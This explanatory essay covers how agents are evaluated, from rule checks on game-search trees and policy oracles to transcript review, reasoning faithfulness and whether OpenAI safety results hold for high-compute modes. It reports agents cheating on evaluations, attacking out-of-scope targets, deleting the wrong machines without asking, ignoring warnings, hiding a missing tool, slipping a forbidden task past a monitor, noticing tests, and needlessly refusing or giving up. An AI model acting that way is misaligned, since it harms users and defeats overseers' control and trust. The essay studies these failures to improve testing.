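1. Store the trees. A database records every state in every search tree, the actions that connect the states, and the predicted chances of winning.
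2. Write a rule. The tester describes something that should never, or almost never, appear in a correct tree.
3. Count the violations. The software turns the rule into a query and shows the number of matches at each decision in the game.
4. Inspect the worst cases. The tester opens a tree that has many matches, and the software highlights them.

A static state rule applies to one predicted state. A transition rule compares a state with the one the world model predicts will follow. A symmetry rule compares two predictions that should mirror each other. To test symmetry, the software swaps the top and bottom lanes in a stored state, runs the learned parts again, and checks that the predicted chances of winning in each lane have swapped too.

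The developers tried the method on an agent that won 80 to 90 percent of its games against opponents without planners. They chose one game it lost, which had 29 decisions and 103,520 predicted transitions.

| Error that the rule matches | Class of rule | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| The health of the enemy's top base rises | transition | 26,540 |
| The health of the agent's own top base rises | transition | 2,403 |
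| The enemy's base is damaged although the agent has no buildings | transition | 6,311 |
| "Immortal" troops appear without a building to produce them | static state | 663 |
| "Baneling" troops appear without a building to produce them | static state | 2 |

About a quarter of the predicted transitions broke the first rule. The errors with immortals were rarer, but 611 of the 663 came at the last decision before the agent lost, in about 17 percent of the states in that tree. The developers suspect that the agent saw too few immortals in training because it rarely bought them, whereas it often bought the cheaper banelings. Developers can use this kind of diagnosis, unlike a win rate, to decide what to add to the training data.

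The counts do not show how much the errors mattered. One violation in the tool's demonstration is a rise from 1,991 to 1,994 health points out of 2,000, which would hardly affect a decision. The developers excluded trivial rises when counting violations for the enemy's base. However, they did not correct the predictions and replay the game, so the errors may not have caused the defeat. They also examined only one game. Running the same queries on games the agent won would show whether the errors were more common in defeats.

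Lam and colleagues assume the planner is sound, so any mistake comes from the learned parts. This is reasonable for a minimax search, but a planner that samples action sequences can fail even with perfect learned parts. For such planners, an evaluator would also need rules about the search itself, such as one that flags any decision where the search did not try every legal action.

To find out whether outsiders could write useful rules, the researchers recruited seven graduate students who had studied reinforcement learning but had never seen the game. After a 30-minute tutorial, the students had the rest of a two-hour session to write as many rules as they could. Of the 126 rules they wrote, 98 were sound, meaning that any violation is a real error, 12 were usually true, and 16 were wrong about the game. Of the 110 usable rules, 61 concerned cause and effect. One student, for example, wrote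 that the agent should have no chance of winning in a lane where its own base has no health left, and the agent broke this rule.

The number of rules a student wrote was a poor guide to how many types of error they covered. One student wrote 41 usable rules, mostly variations on the limits of a few quantities, while another wrote 13 that covered 10 of the 15 types the researchers identified.

### Deciding whether an action was a mistake

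A prediction that breaks the rules of the game is certainly wrong. An action that led to a loss is harder to judge, because the position may already have been lost. In software testing, a *test oracle* is whatever is used to decide whether an output is correct. An oracle for an agent's actions has to establish whether the agent could have done better.

In 2022, Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, in *Debugging a Policy*, built this requirement into their definition of a bug. A situation s is a bug in a policy π if

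|V^π(s) − V*(s)| > 0

where V^π(s) is the result when π acts from s onwards, and V*(s) is the best result that any policy could get from there. If a falling rock hits a car that could not have avoided it, the driving policy has no bug in that situation.

Checking this condition exactly requires solving the planning problem, and people often train a policy because they cannot do that. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore asked whether estimates would be enough, and proved that optimistic ones cannot confirm a bug. If a policy delivers a parcel in 12 steps, a proof that every route takes at least 8 steps does not rule out 12 being the best. Finding a 10-step route proves that the policy has a bug and wastes at least 2 steps. The tester therefore needs a search that finds a better solution than the agent's.

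A test can sometimes use known solutions instead of running a new search. *New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues) uses an oracle that records the best known cost for each situation seen so far. If it has recorded a cost of 5 for one situation and can prove that the cost of solving another is at least 2 lower, the second has a solution of cost 3 or less. A policy whose solution to the second situation costs 4 therefore has a bug.

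To find situations worth testing, their software takes random walks from the start of a task, favouring places where the policy's route seems to contain a detour. In a task based on unloading aircraft parts at Airbus, favouring these places raised the share of test situations that the oracle confirmed as bugs from 36 to 52 percent. On a floor-tiling task it lowered the share from 11 to 5 percent, so an evaluator should keep some unguided tests.

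A bug by this definition can be far from the mistake that causes it. If a car turns a corner and, 27 steps later, accelerates into a wall, the situation at the corner is a bug even though turning the corner was not the mistake. It is a bug because the run from there ends badly and another policy could have avoided that. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) defines a *fault* to isolate the mistake. A situation is safe if some policy can guarantee that no accident will follow, whatever chance events occur. A fault is an action that the policy takes in a safe situation and that could lead to an unsafe one.

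Every avoidable accident contains at least one fault. The run starts in a safe situation and ends in an unsafe one, so some action must take it from safe to unsafe. A run can contain several faults because the agent may take a risky action that turns out well and then take another.

The researchers' software first looks for runs that end in accidents, choosing chance events that bring the agent closer to danger. It then works backwards from each accident, searching for a safe alternative from the situations along the run. One of their search algorithms found at least one fault in 86 percent of the accidents, and nearly always exactly one. In the remaining runs, either the accident was unavoidable from the start or the search could not determine whether it was.

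Jain and colleagues usually confirmed a bug in less than a second, but they tested small networks that act without a planner, on tasks such as sliding-tile puzzles, balancing a pole and stopping a truck before the end of a line. The same definitions apply to an agent with a planner, since the agent as a whole still turns situations into actions, but the tests take much more compute because every action requires a search. The oracle should use the real rules or a trusted simulator, because if it searches with the agent's own world model, it will share the agent's errors.

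### KataGo against perfect play

The best oracle is an exact solver, and one exists for certain Go endgames. When secure stones divide the board into separate small areas, a solver can analyse each area and combine the results to find every winning move. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) compares KataGo's moves with such a solver's. It uses 22 textbook problems in which White can win by half a point, versions of those problems with clearer boundaries, and positions from games that the solver had played perfectly.

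| Positions | Number | Winning moves, strong network alone | Winning moves, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Versions with clearer boundaries | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified versions of one problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The researchers then had KataGo, using 500 visits per move, play matches against the solver. From the perfect-game positions, KataGo kept its win in 90.8 percent of games. A small error rate per move is enough to produce this many losses. For example, an agent that finds a winning move 98.3 percent of the time, independently on each move, gets five in a row right only 92 percent of the time.

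With the strong network, the success rate rose and then fell as the search limit increased from 100 to 102,400 visits. In one problem, KataGo found a winning move from about 1,600 visits, then switched to a losing move in deeper searches. According to the search record, it switched because it gave winning and losing moves similarly high chances of success, so its earlier correct choice was partly luck. An evaluator who recorded only the move at 1,600 visits would have marked it correct without noticing that KataGo had misunderstood the problem.

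In another problem, KataGo never found the only winning move. After 25,600 visits, nearly all further visits went to a losing move, and the search gave every move less than a 40 percent chance of winning. Husna and Müller suggest measuring the errors in these estimates separately for winning moves, whose estimates should approach 100 percent, and losing moves, whose estimates should approach 0. This test would detect a misjudged position whichever move the agent played.

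These endgames are artificial and the losses are often by a tiny margin, so we can't infer much from them about KataGo's chances against a human. But strength against people is also weak evidence of perfect play. Husna and Müller cite an earlier study of the board game Awari, where two leading programs that people had thought were almost perfect chose a correct move only 82 and 87 percent of the time.

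### Comparing related tasks

Most tasks have no exact solver, but a tester can still check whether an agent's results on two related tasks are consistent. This is called *metamorphic testing*. *MetaSpace* (2026), which applies it to robots' spatial reasoning, gives the example of a program that calculates sines. Since sin(x) and sin(π − x) are equal, a tester who knows neither value can still tell that the program has an error if it returns different numbers for them. The symmetry rules for Tug of War apply the same idea to predictions inside the search tree.

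Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing*, applied metamorphic testing to whole tasks in simulated homes. They tested four learned models that pick the most likely next action without search. One agent took 367 steps to find a toilet. When told to visit an intermediate target first, it took 113 steps for the whole trip. Requiring an extra stop cannot shorten the shortest route, so the original route was not the shortest.

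Their other tests replaced one action halfway through with an unrelated one, narrowed the camera's view, or changed the lighting and materials. None of these changes should make a shorter route possible, but on average 31.9 percent of tests produced one.

This does not mean that the agents made bad decisions in 31.9 percent of tasks. An agent that does not know where the toilet is may sensibly search the wrong room first, and a detour may happen to take it past the right one. If route lengths varied at random, the altered run would be shorter about half the time. The most common kind of violation was a route more than a fifth shorter, but luck can make a big difference when an agent explores a house. Comparing averages over several runs of each version would be more convincing.

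A language-model agent can be tested in the same way. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares the final state of the system rather than the agent's words or the steps it took. Two differently worded requests for the same meeting, for example, should leave the same entry in the calendar. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing policies, notes that passing such tests is necessary but not sufficient for correctness. An agent that ignored every request would pass, because it would also leave identical calendars.

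### Reading transcripts

A language-model agent in a harness usually leaves a *transcript* of its instructions, messages, tool calls and tool outputs, rather than a search tree. In October 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reported on 6,390 transcripts from nine models attempting 71 capture-the-flag tasks. The institute wanted to know whether the models' pass rates reflected their real abilities.

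Some failures had little to do with ability. One agent refused the task in 10 percent of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy-violation detector in 30 percent. Several often gave up on difficult tasks, in effect declaring the task unsolvable in about 30 percent of their messages. Two models called a tool less than half the time, although the harness instructions were to call one on every turn.

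Such findings change what a score means. If an agent solves 45 percent of its attempts and refuses 10 percent, it solves half of the rest. An attacker who found a way around the refusals might therefore do better than the pass rate suggests.

Transcripts can also show that a score is too high. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has described using AI tools to search transcripts for cheating and fix the affected evaluations. A score that counts successes achieved by cheating partly measures the agent's ability to exploit the test.

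People cannot read all of this material. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, which introduces a search tool called Docent, reports that a single transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. AISI has released two tools, Inspect Scout and Transect. These tools use language models to find passages that may deserve attention, but people still need to check the results. Suppose 1 percent of 6,390 transcripts contain cheating, and a scanner detects 90 percent of those but also flags 2 percent of the honest ones. It will flag about 58 cheating transcripts and 127 honest ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged transcripts will be honest. A reviewer could feasibly check all 185 but would never see the six or so cheating transcripts that the scanner missed.

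### Does written reasoning show what drove the action?

The record of a tree search contains the direct cause of the action, since the agent plays the move with the most visits. The reasoning in a transcript may not contain the cause, because a model could write one argument and act for another reason. Researchers call reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer or action.

One way to test whether an agent's reasoning affects its action is to change the reasoning and see whether the action changes. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) gave two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, a log saying whether a file was locked, and had them reason about it before deciding whether to move the file. With their own reasoning, they never moved a locked file. The researchers then left the log unchanged but inserted reasoning written for a version where the file was unlocked. The models moved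 the locked file in 43 of 114 cases and 41 of 104, almost exactly as often as when the file really was unlocked. In this task, the written reasoning affected the action more than the log did.

The effects are much weaker on other tasks. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed individual reasoning steps from 16 models' answers. For general-purpose models, fewer than 18 percent of the steps were necessary for the answer. For o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length, the figure was 74 to 88 percent on five of six tasks but 24 percent on medical questions. This method may underestimate the role of reasoning, because removing a step does not change the answer if another step repeats its information.

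Reasoning that affects the action can still omit part of the cause. In a common test, researchers put a hint at the answer in the prompt. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews several such studies, in which models often followed the hint without mentioning it. It also cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) studies reasoning models and cites earlier work in which they did better on one hint test than models without reasoning training. It also cites findings that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

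The problem also occurs without artificial hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes models that answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", with reasoning to support each answer. It also reports actions that nobody could have predicted from the model's reasoning, even though the reasoning contained no false explanation.

For agents, the gap may lie between the reasoning and the stated decision. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) studied language models playing poker in a simulator that supplies a correct reference action for every decision, and found that this step was the main weakness. In about a third of the interpretable errors by Anthropic's model Haiku, the model estimated the inputs correctly, stated a rule, and then drew a conclusion that contradicted it. When it broke its own rule, it chose the more cautious action 99.5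 percent of the time. Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically cut these contradictions from 13.9 to 6.8 percent of decisions, so they were partly a habit and not a limit on its ability.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rate reasoning for legibility, meaning whether a person can follow it, and coverage, meaning whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Both ratings are useful to a reviewer, but they don't establish that the reasoning produced the answer, because a complete and readable argument that the model invented to justify its answer could score well on both.

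If the harness logs tool calls and their outputs correctly, an evaluator can rely on them to establish what an agent did. The agent's stated reasoning is weaker evidence of why it acted that way. Before using that reasoning to explain an important decision, the evaluator can rerun the decision with the reasoning altered to see whether the action depends on it. The evaluator can also rerun the decision with a suspected hidden influence removed from the prompt, to see whether the action depends on something the reasoning leaves out.

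### When the record cannot be checked

Testers can write rules only about states that people can interpret, so Lam and colleagues exclude agents like MuZero, whose trees contain the network's internal states instead of board positions. A tester cannot check that a base's health never rises without knowing which numbers represent its health. A tester can still check such an agent from outside, for example by rotating a Go position, which should rotate the recommended moves and leave the estimated chance of winning unchanged. A tester can also compare the reward that the model predicted for an action with the reward the agent received. Neither check covers the imagined positions deeper in the tree.

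Large trees take too long to check by hand. At one second per visit, a person would need almost four months without a break to go through a 10-million-visit search. A database query can cover millions of positions. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, had a language model answer questions about recorded trees from a small game in which an agent crosses slippery ice. Of 21 explanations, 15 mentioned all the key evidence that the researchers checked for.

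An explanation can mention the evidence and still contain errors. In the researchers' own example, the explanation gives the risk of moving down as 34.1 percent and a few lines later as 78.4 percent. It also ignores one of the available actions. Using a language model to summarise a reliable record can therefore bring back the problems of written reasoning. An older approach, *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (2024), translates users' questions into logical formulas and checks them against the tree. It calculates its answers, but it handles only questions that fit its prepared categories.

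Rules also depend on what the people who write them know. The students in the Tug of War study got 16 of their 126 rules wrong, and a wrong rule produces false alarms. A missing rule is worse because it produces no alarm. Before a trained opponent found the cyclic attack on KataGo, few people would have thought to write a rule about rings of stones. Now an evaluator could flag any search that estimates a 99 percent chance of winning when the opponent captures a large group a few moves later. Ordinary games would seldom trigger this rule, so the evaluator should run it on search trees from games against the trained opponent.

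## Whether safety results for a model hold for its high-compute modes

An evaluator who has tested one configuration of an agent thoroughly must still decide which other configurations the results apply to. Language-model companies often sell one trained model in several modes, so they face this question with every release. The ordinary mode answers once, while a high-compute mode uses more compute on the same request by reasoning for longer, running several attempts in parallel or handing parts of the task to copies of the model.

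Running every safety test in every mode is expensive, so developers test the ordinary mode in detail and assume that most results carry over to the high-compute modes. They publish those results in a *system card*, a report on a model's risks and safeguards that is usually released with the model. OpenAI's cards are the most useful for examining this assumption because OpenAI states it openly in them and includes some relevant results.

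### The dispute over OpenAI's Pro modes

When OpenAI released o3-pro in 2025, it referred readers to the system card for ordinary o3, since both used the same underlying model. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains this reasoning more fully for GPT-5's Pro mode, which is the ordinary reasoning model with a setting that uses parallel compute. OpenAI therefore treated the ordinary model's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro and did not rerun the tests.

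OpenAI made one exception and also ran its biological evaluations on GPT-5's Pro mode, because GPT-5 was near the threshold for "High" biological capability and parallel compute can raise test scores. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for tracking dangerous abilities, a model has "High" biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The dispute grew in March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro with a system card that covered only the ordinary GPT-5.4 Thinking. Safety researchers outside the company objected that what may have been the most capable system on the market had no published safety results. They thought it very unlikely that Pro was catastrophically dangerous, mainly because OpenAI's filters also screen its output, but they complained that nobody outside the company could see how far the best available system had advanced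 in areas such as biology and hacking.

The main defence of OpenAI's practice is that outsiders can build something like a Pro mode themselves, by sending the ordinary model the same question many times and asking it to pick the best reply. A company that has properly judged a model safe to release has therefore already judged it safe for people who do this. But that holds only if the company tested the ordinary model with this kind of elicitation, and OpenAI describes its capability results for GPT-5.5 as a lower bound that longer runs or different scaffolding could exceed. A ready-made mode also gives the extra ability to people who would never have built one.

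In the April 2026 card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI (2026) still generally treats the ordinary model's results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, but it broadens the exception. It tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. The two sides now disagree mostly about which cases meet that condition and whether outsiders can check OpenAI's judgement.

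### The proxy argument

The argument for relying on the ordinary model's results has three premises.

1. The high-compute mode uses the same trained weights as the ordinary mode.
2. The model's dispositions, such as whether it refuses harmful requests or deceives its users, are the same in both modes.
3. The extra compute does not raise the model's abilities enough to cross a threshold that would call for stronger safeguards.

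OpenAI knows whether the first premise is true, and there is no reason to doubt its statement that the policy is the same. But the configuration also includes the number of attempts, the scorer that chooses among them and the prompts, all of which can differ. The argument therefore depends on the other two premises as well. Results on refusals or honesty carry over only if the second premise is true, and results on dangerous abilities carry over only if the third is.

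### Do dispositions stay the same?

A model can behave very differently under different instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in simulated workplaces where an agent might spend money or share data without permission. GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous flagship, caused an outcome of this kind in 18.8 percent of tasks. With a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, that rate was 8.0 percent, and the rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0 to 7.4 percent.

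The AI Security Institute found an even larger effect in GPT-6 Astra. It gave the model difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. So if a high-compute mode adds or changes instructions, having the same weights is weak evidence that the model will behave the same way.

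It is harder to tell whether safety results hold for a mode that changes only the amount of reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol went beyond what users wanted more often than GPT-5.5 did. In one case, a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it deleted work on three others without asking. OpenAI suspects that part of the increase comes from Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning efforts, which its employees use widely. It also saw stronger effects with prompts that emphasised persistence. Because the reported increase is between two models, running Sol on the same tasks at several levels of effort would better test whether effort itself changes this behaviour.

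Other results suggest that more reasoning can make a model easier to supervise. Some safeguards use a second model, called a monitor, to check the first one's reasoning for misbehaviour. OpenAI found that monitors generally work better when the reasoning is longer. When testers told Astra to carry out a forbidden side task without alerting the monitor, it succeeded more often at low reasoning effort. When it reasoned more, it seemed more likely to reveal what it was doing. For this safeguard, the lowest-compute mode may be the riskiest, and an evaluator who tested only the highest-compute mode would miss that.

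Even the effort setting is only a rough guide to how much a model reasons. In another evaluation, testers told Astra to attack a decoy system and mentioned that a monitor would read its reasoning. Some of its successful attacks at the highest effort settings contained no written reasoning.

#### A model that recognises the test

Comparing modes is also difficult because models sometimes notice that they are being tested. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found signs of this in Astra's reasoning in 41.1 percent of samples at the second-highest effort setting and 50.6 percent at the highest.

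Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the runs where it does not recognise a test and never in the others. With Apollo's figures, it would misbehave in 5.9 percent of runs at the lower setting and 4.9 percent at the higher one. The higher setting would look safer even though the model behaved identically towards real users at both. Some of the extra awareness may also reflect longer output, which gives the model more chances to mention a suspicion it would have had anyway. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

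#### Longer time budgets and longer jobs

OpenAI came closest to testing the second premise directly when it launched Dots in September 2026. Dots are always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, often delegate work to subagents, and have a time budget that guides how long they work. Before the launch, OpenAI reran some of its alignment tests on Astra with simulated budgets, giving the model a deadline and tools to check the clock and wait.

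| Setting | Worked around a restriction after a warning | Did not admit that its search tool was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum reasoning effort | 17.4% | 1.6% |
| 4-minute budget | 17.2% | 3.0% |
| 30-minute budget | 15.4% | 3.3% |
| 4-hour budget | 15.4% | 3.3% |
| 1-year budget | 15.0% | 2.5% |

The first column supports the proxy argument, since a much longer budget did not make Astra more likely to ignore a warning. OpenAI cautions that the lowest figure may mean only that the model engaged less with the task, because a one-year budget is unlike anything in its training. The second column is less clear, because the failure rate with a time budget is up to twice the rate at maximum effort. OpenAI points out that all these rates are far below GPT-5.6 Sol's 77.8 percent. That comparison is useful for deciding whether the new product is an improvement, but deciding whether one mode can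 stand in for another requires comparing 1.6 with 3.3 percent, and it is hard to tell whether that doubling is real without the number of samples.

The amount of work mattered more than the time allowed. In another test, a dot carried out a first task, several related ones and a final one, and had to infer how far its permission extended each time. OpenAI flagged moderate violations of those limits in 8.6 percent of samples with five tasks between the first and last, and in 19.7 percent with ten.

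Some increase is unavoidable because more tasks give more chances to go wrong. If each task carried the same independent risk, a rate of 8.6 percent over seven tasks would imply about 14 percent over twelve. The remaining gap might be noise, or limits might become harder to track as a job goes on. In either case, testing a single short task underestimates how often a mode built for long jobs will exceed its permission at least once.

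OpenAI has not published measurements of how often agents working for the same user communicate with one another, though it noticed them doing so in internal testing. A mode that splits a job among dozens of subagents depends on that kind of communication. OpenAI did measure whether Astra would contact unknown agents and follow their instructions, and found that it almost never did what they asked.

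The second premise is therefore roughly right for some dispositions and wrong for others, and an evaluator can't tell from the weights which are which. In parallel modes, the scorer also changes how often rare outputs reach the user.

### Are the gains too small to matter?

The GPT-5.5 card includes two direct comparisons of dangerous abilities between the ordinary model and Pro. The first uses a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological threats. OpenAI's benchmark is 80 percent, the score reached by a consensus of experts. Excluding refusals, GPT-5.5 scored below the benchmark and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67 percent.

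OpenAI's later cards describe the test as having 60 questions, so 80 percent is 48 correct answers and 81.67 percent is 49. The standard error of a score near 80 percent is about 5 points. Although the two models' scores fall on opposite sides of the line, Pro may therefore be no better than an expert consensus and the ordinary model no worse. The result also changed nothing in practice because OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.5 as High in biology. It does show that the third premise can fail when the ordinary model is close to a threshold, since a small gain is then enough to cross it.

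The second comparison is a test of general biochemistry.

| Model | Score | Gain over GPT-5.4 Thinking (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 30.97% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 32.32% | 1.35 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 39.26% | 8.29 |

Switching GPT-5.5 to Pro raised the score by 6.9 points, about five times as much as moving from one model generation to the next. Results from the ordinary models alone would have shown almost no progress in this field.

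OpenAI had decided beforehand that a 30 percent jump would call for further investigation. It measures the jump in percentage points, which puts Pro far below the trigger. As a proportion of the earlier score, however, Pro's gain is 27 percent, and the trigger would be a score of 40.3 percent, one point above Pro's result. The ordinary model is well below the trigger on both readings, so the ambiguity matters only for Pro, which OpenAI tests less often.

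#### Tests that already include parallel attempts

Some tests of the ordinary model already account for what a parallel mode can do. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 on each capture-the-flag task 16 times and scored it by pass@12. In its simulated networks, a scenario counted as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeded. Both methods give credit if any of a dozen or more attempts succeeds, as if a perfect scorer had picked the best one. A Pro mode that made no more attempts than that, with the same budget for each, should therefore do no better.

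The proxy argument is weaker for tests scored on a single attempt, as several of OpenAI's biology tests are. Repeated attempts can make a large difference. When Irregular tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI on 11 long hacking challenges, the model's average success rate was 26 percent, but it solved 7 of the challenges (64 percent) at least once. Someone who could make as many attempts as Irregular did, and recognise a success, would have solved those 7.

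A saturated test cannot show a difference between the modes. OpenAI did not run its capture-the-flag tasks on GPT-5.5 Pro because the ordinary model had already reached the top of the scale. That is a good reason to skip the test, but measuring the difference between the modes would require a harder one.

#### Whether breadth was the bottleneck

There is also evidence for the third premise. In April 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a research harness that could pursue many lines of investigation in parallel for days, and asked it to find and exploit flaws in heavily protected software. The model found credible flaws but never built a complete working attack. OpenAI said that the model lacked judgement about which leads deserved deeper work, and that breadth of search was not the main problem. If so, running more copies would have helped little, and OpenAI had reason to rate the model below "Critical",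 the highest level of its framework.

This conclusion held for one or two model generations. In September 2026, OpenAI's experts gave GPT-6 Astra a similar assignment, with its reasoning effort set to Ultra and up to 64 subagents. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this browser build lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

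Here proxies are hardly an issue, because part of the evidence came from a very high-compute configuration and the resulting classification applies to the whole model. For dangerous abilities, it is much safer to infer from high compute to low than the reverse. If a model fails a hard task with the largest budget and the best harness, it will usually fail with less. Success with a small budget likewise implies success with a large one, but failure with a small budget is very little evidence of failure with a large one, as the AI Security Institute showed when performance rose with the token budget.

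### What would make a proxy claim checkable

A developer who calls one mode a proxy for another is predicting that tests of both would give nearly the same results. Readers now mostly have to take that prediction on trust. Three kinds of evidence would let them check it without a full set of tests for every mode.

#### Matched runs

In a matched run, both modes attempt the same tasks with the same tools, prompts and grader. OpenAI's time-budget tests are a partial example. Such a comparison is informative only if the largest difference the developer would accept is set in advance and there are enough samples to rule out a larger one.

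Suppose the true rate of ignoring warnings is 17 percent in both modes, and the developer wants to show that the high-compute rate is at most 5 percentage points above the ordinary one. With the usual settings (a 5 percent risk of wrongly accepting a mode that is exactly 5 points worse, and an 80 percent chance of accepting one that is equally good), this takes about 700 runs in each mode. Ruling out a difference of 1 point takes about 17,000. A developer can probably do 700 runs per mode for a few important tests. A result of "no significant difference" from 50 runs would be almost no evidence that the modes are similar, because so small a comparison could miss even a large difference.

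#### A stated margin

For abilities, the developer can state how far the ordinary model is from the threshold and how much the high-compute mode typically adds. OpenAI applied this reasoning informally when it ran GPT-5 Pro on biology tests because the ordinary model was near the threshold. A written rule might require testing the high-compute mode separately whenever the ordinary model's score plus the largest gain seen from earlier Pro modes on similar tests would reach the threshold.

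In one of OpenAI's biology tests, models score comfortably below the threshold. The model predicts how well variants of a harmless virus will assemble, which OpenAI treats as a stand-in for some dangerous design skills. The score is the correlation between these predictions and laboratory results, and the threshold is 0.600. GPT-5.5 scored 0.528, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.529, GPT-6 Astra 0.528 and the smaller GPT-6 Sol 0.534. Because all four scores are within 0.006 of each other, something other than general ability seems to be limiting the models, and it would be surprising if parallel attempts closed a gap of about 0.07. Even so, a single run in the high-compute mode would be better evidence than this inference.

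A margin is also meaningful only if the threshold stays fixed. On a test of identifying which designed proteins bind to a target, OpenAI proposed a threshold of 50 percent in April 2026 and used 30 percent in July. On a test of designing DNA sequences, it raised the threshold from 80 to 90 percent over the same period. Both changes may be justified, and OpenAI cites a survey of 20 experts for the newer values, but a proxy claim based on an old margin would need to be rechecked after each change.

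#### Forecasts of rare outputs

Matched runs cannot settle whether a high-compute mode changes the rate of very rare behaviour. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees, OpenAI flagged serious overreach by Astra 34 times, or about once in 1,600 tasks. A comparison of 1,000 tasks in a high-compute mode would probably find one case or none, even if the mode had doubled the rate.

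The method of Jones, Tong and colleagues can forecast such rates from a small test by extrapolating how the worst query's elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. In a simplified example, the worst of 100 queries produces a harmful answer once in 10⁴ samples, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10³. The exponent shrinks from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. If it keeps shrinking by that factor with every tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will have an exponent of 2.25, or about one harmful answer in 180 samples, and the worst of 100,000 will have an exponent of 1.69, or about one in 50. The forecasts are typically accurate to within a factor of ten, which is enough to show that a risk is far below a limit but not that two modes differ by a factor of two.

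The method also takes more compute on a high-compute mode. An evaluator can sometimes calculate the probability of a particular answer directly from an ordinary model's outputs. A mode that selects among several answers doesn't provide this probability, so the evaluator has to estimate it by running the mode many times on each query.

A mode that picks one of n parallel answers can be checked with less compute if the developer has access to the scorer. The developer takes harmful answers that the ordinary model has given, places each among n − 1 normal answers to the same query, and counts how often the scorer picks it. If the scorer picks the harmful answer more than one time in n, the mode will return such answers more often than the ordinary model does. With eight answers, this threshold is 12.5 percent, so a scorer that picked the harmful answer 30 percent of the time would make such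 answers about 2.4 times as common, and one that picked it 5 percent of the time would cut their frequency by more than half. The calculation assumes that harmful answers are rare enough that two seldom appear together, and it does not work for a mode that combines several drafts into a new answer.

#### Simulated deployment

OpenAI forecasts rare behaviour with another method, called deployment simulation. It takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes the final reply, has the new model write a replacement, and uses automatic graders to count policy violations. OpenAI used GPT-5.5 conversations to predict that GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy in about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns.

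OpenAI tested the method by simulating GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations and comparing the results with what GPT-5.5 had actually done. The median error in the simulated rates was a factor of 1.2 for banned content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT, and half the categories had larger errors. With an error factor of 1.5, a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 would typically correspond to a true rate between 7 and 15. OpenAI found that some of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance.

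This is a stronger test than most safety results receive, and the model rarely suspects that the simulated conversations are an evaluation. But it is limited as evidence about a high-compute mode, because the conversations come from people using the modes that already existed, who may ask a more powerful one for different things. Replacing only the final turn also misses errors that build up over a long job, as they did in the chained tasks. A developer could reduce the first problem by running the same conversations in both the ordinary and high-compute modes and reporting the ratio of the two rates. Because both runs would share a simulator and graders, many of their errors would cancel out.

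### What OpenAI's framework asks of a test

OpenAI's framework does not specify a compute budget for its High or Critical levels. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. Whether a model can do either may depend on whether it has an hour or a week, and whether it works alone or with 64 subagents.

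One natural reading is that a model reaches the level if any configuration that people could realistically use reaches it. On this reading, results for an ordinary mode can show that a model has reached the level, but they can't rule it out by themselves. OpenAI is moving in this direction. Since GPT-5.6, its cards have shown performance as a curve over reasoning effort instead of a single number, and the Astra card reports several alignment results at maximum effort. But these curves don't show what other ways of using compute, such as parallel attempts or teams of agents, would add.

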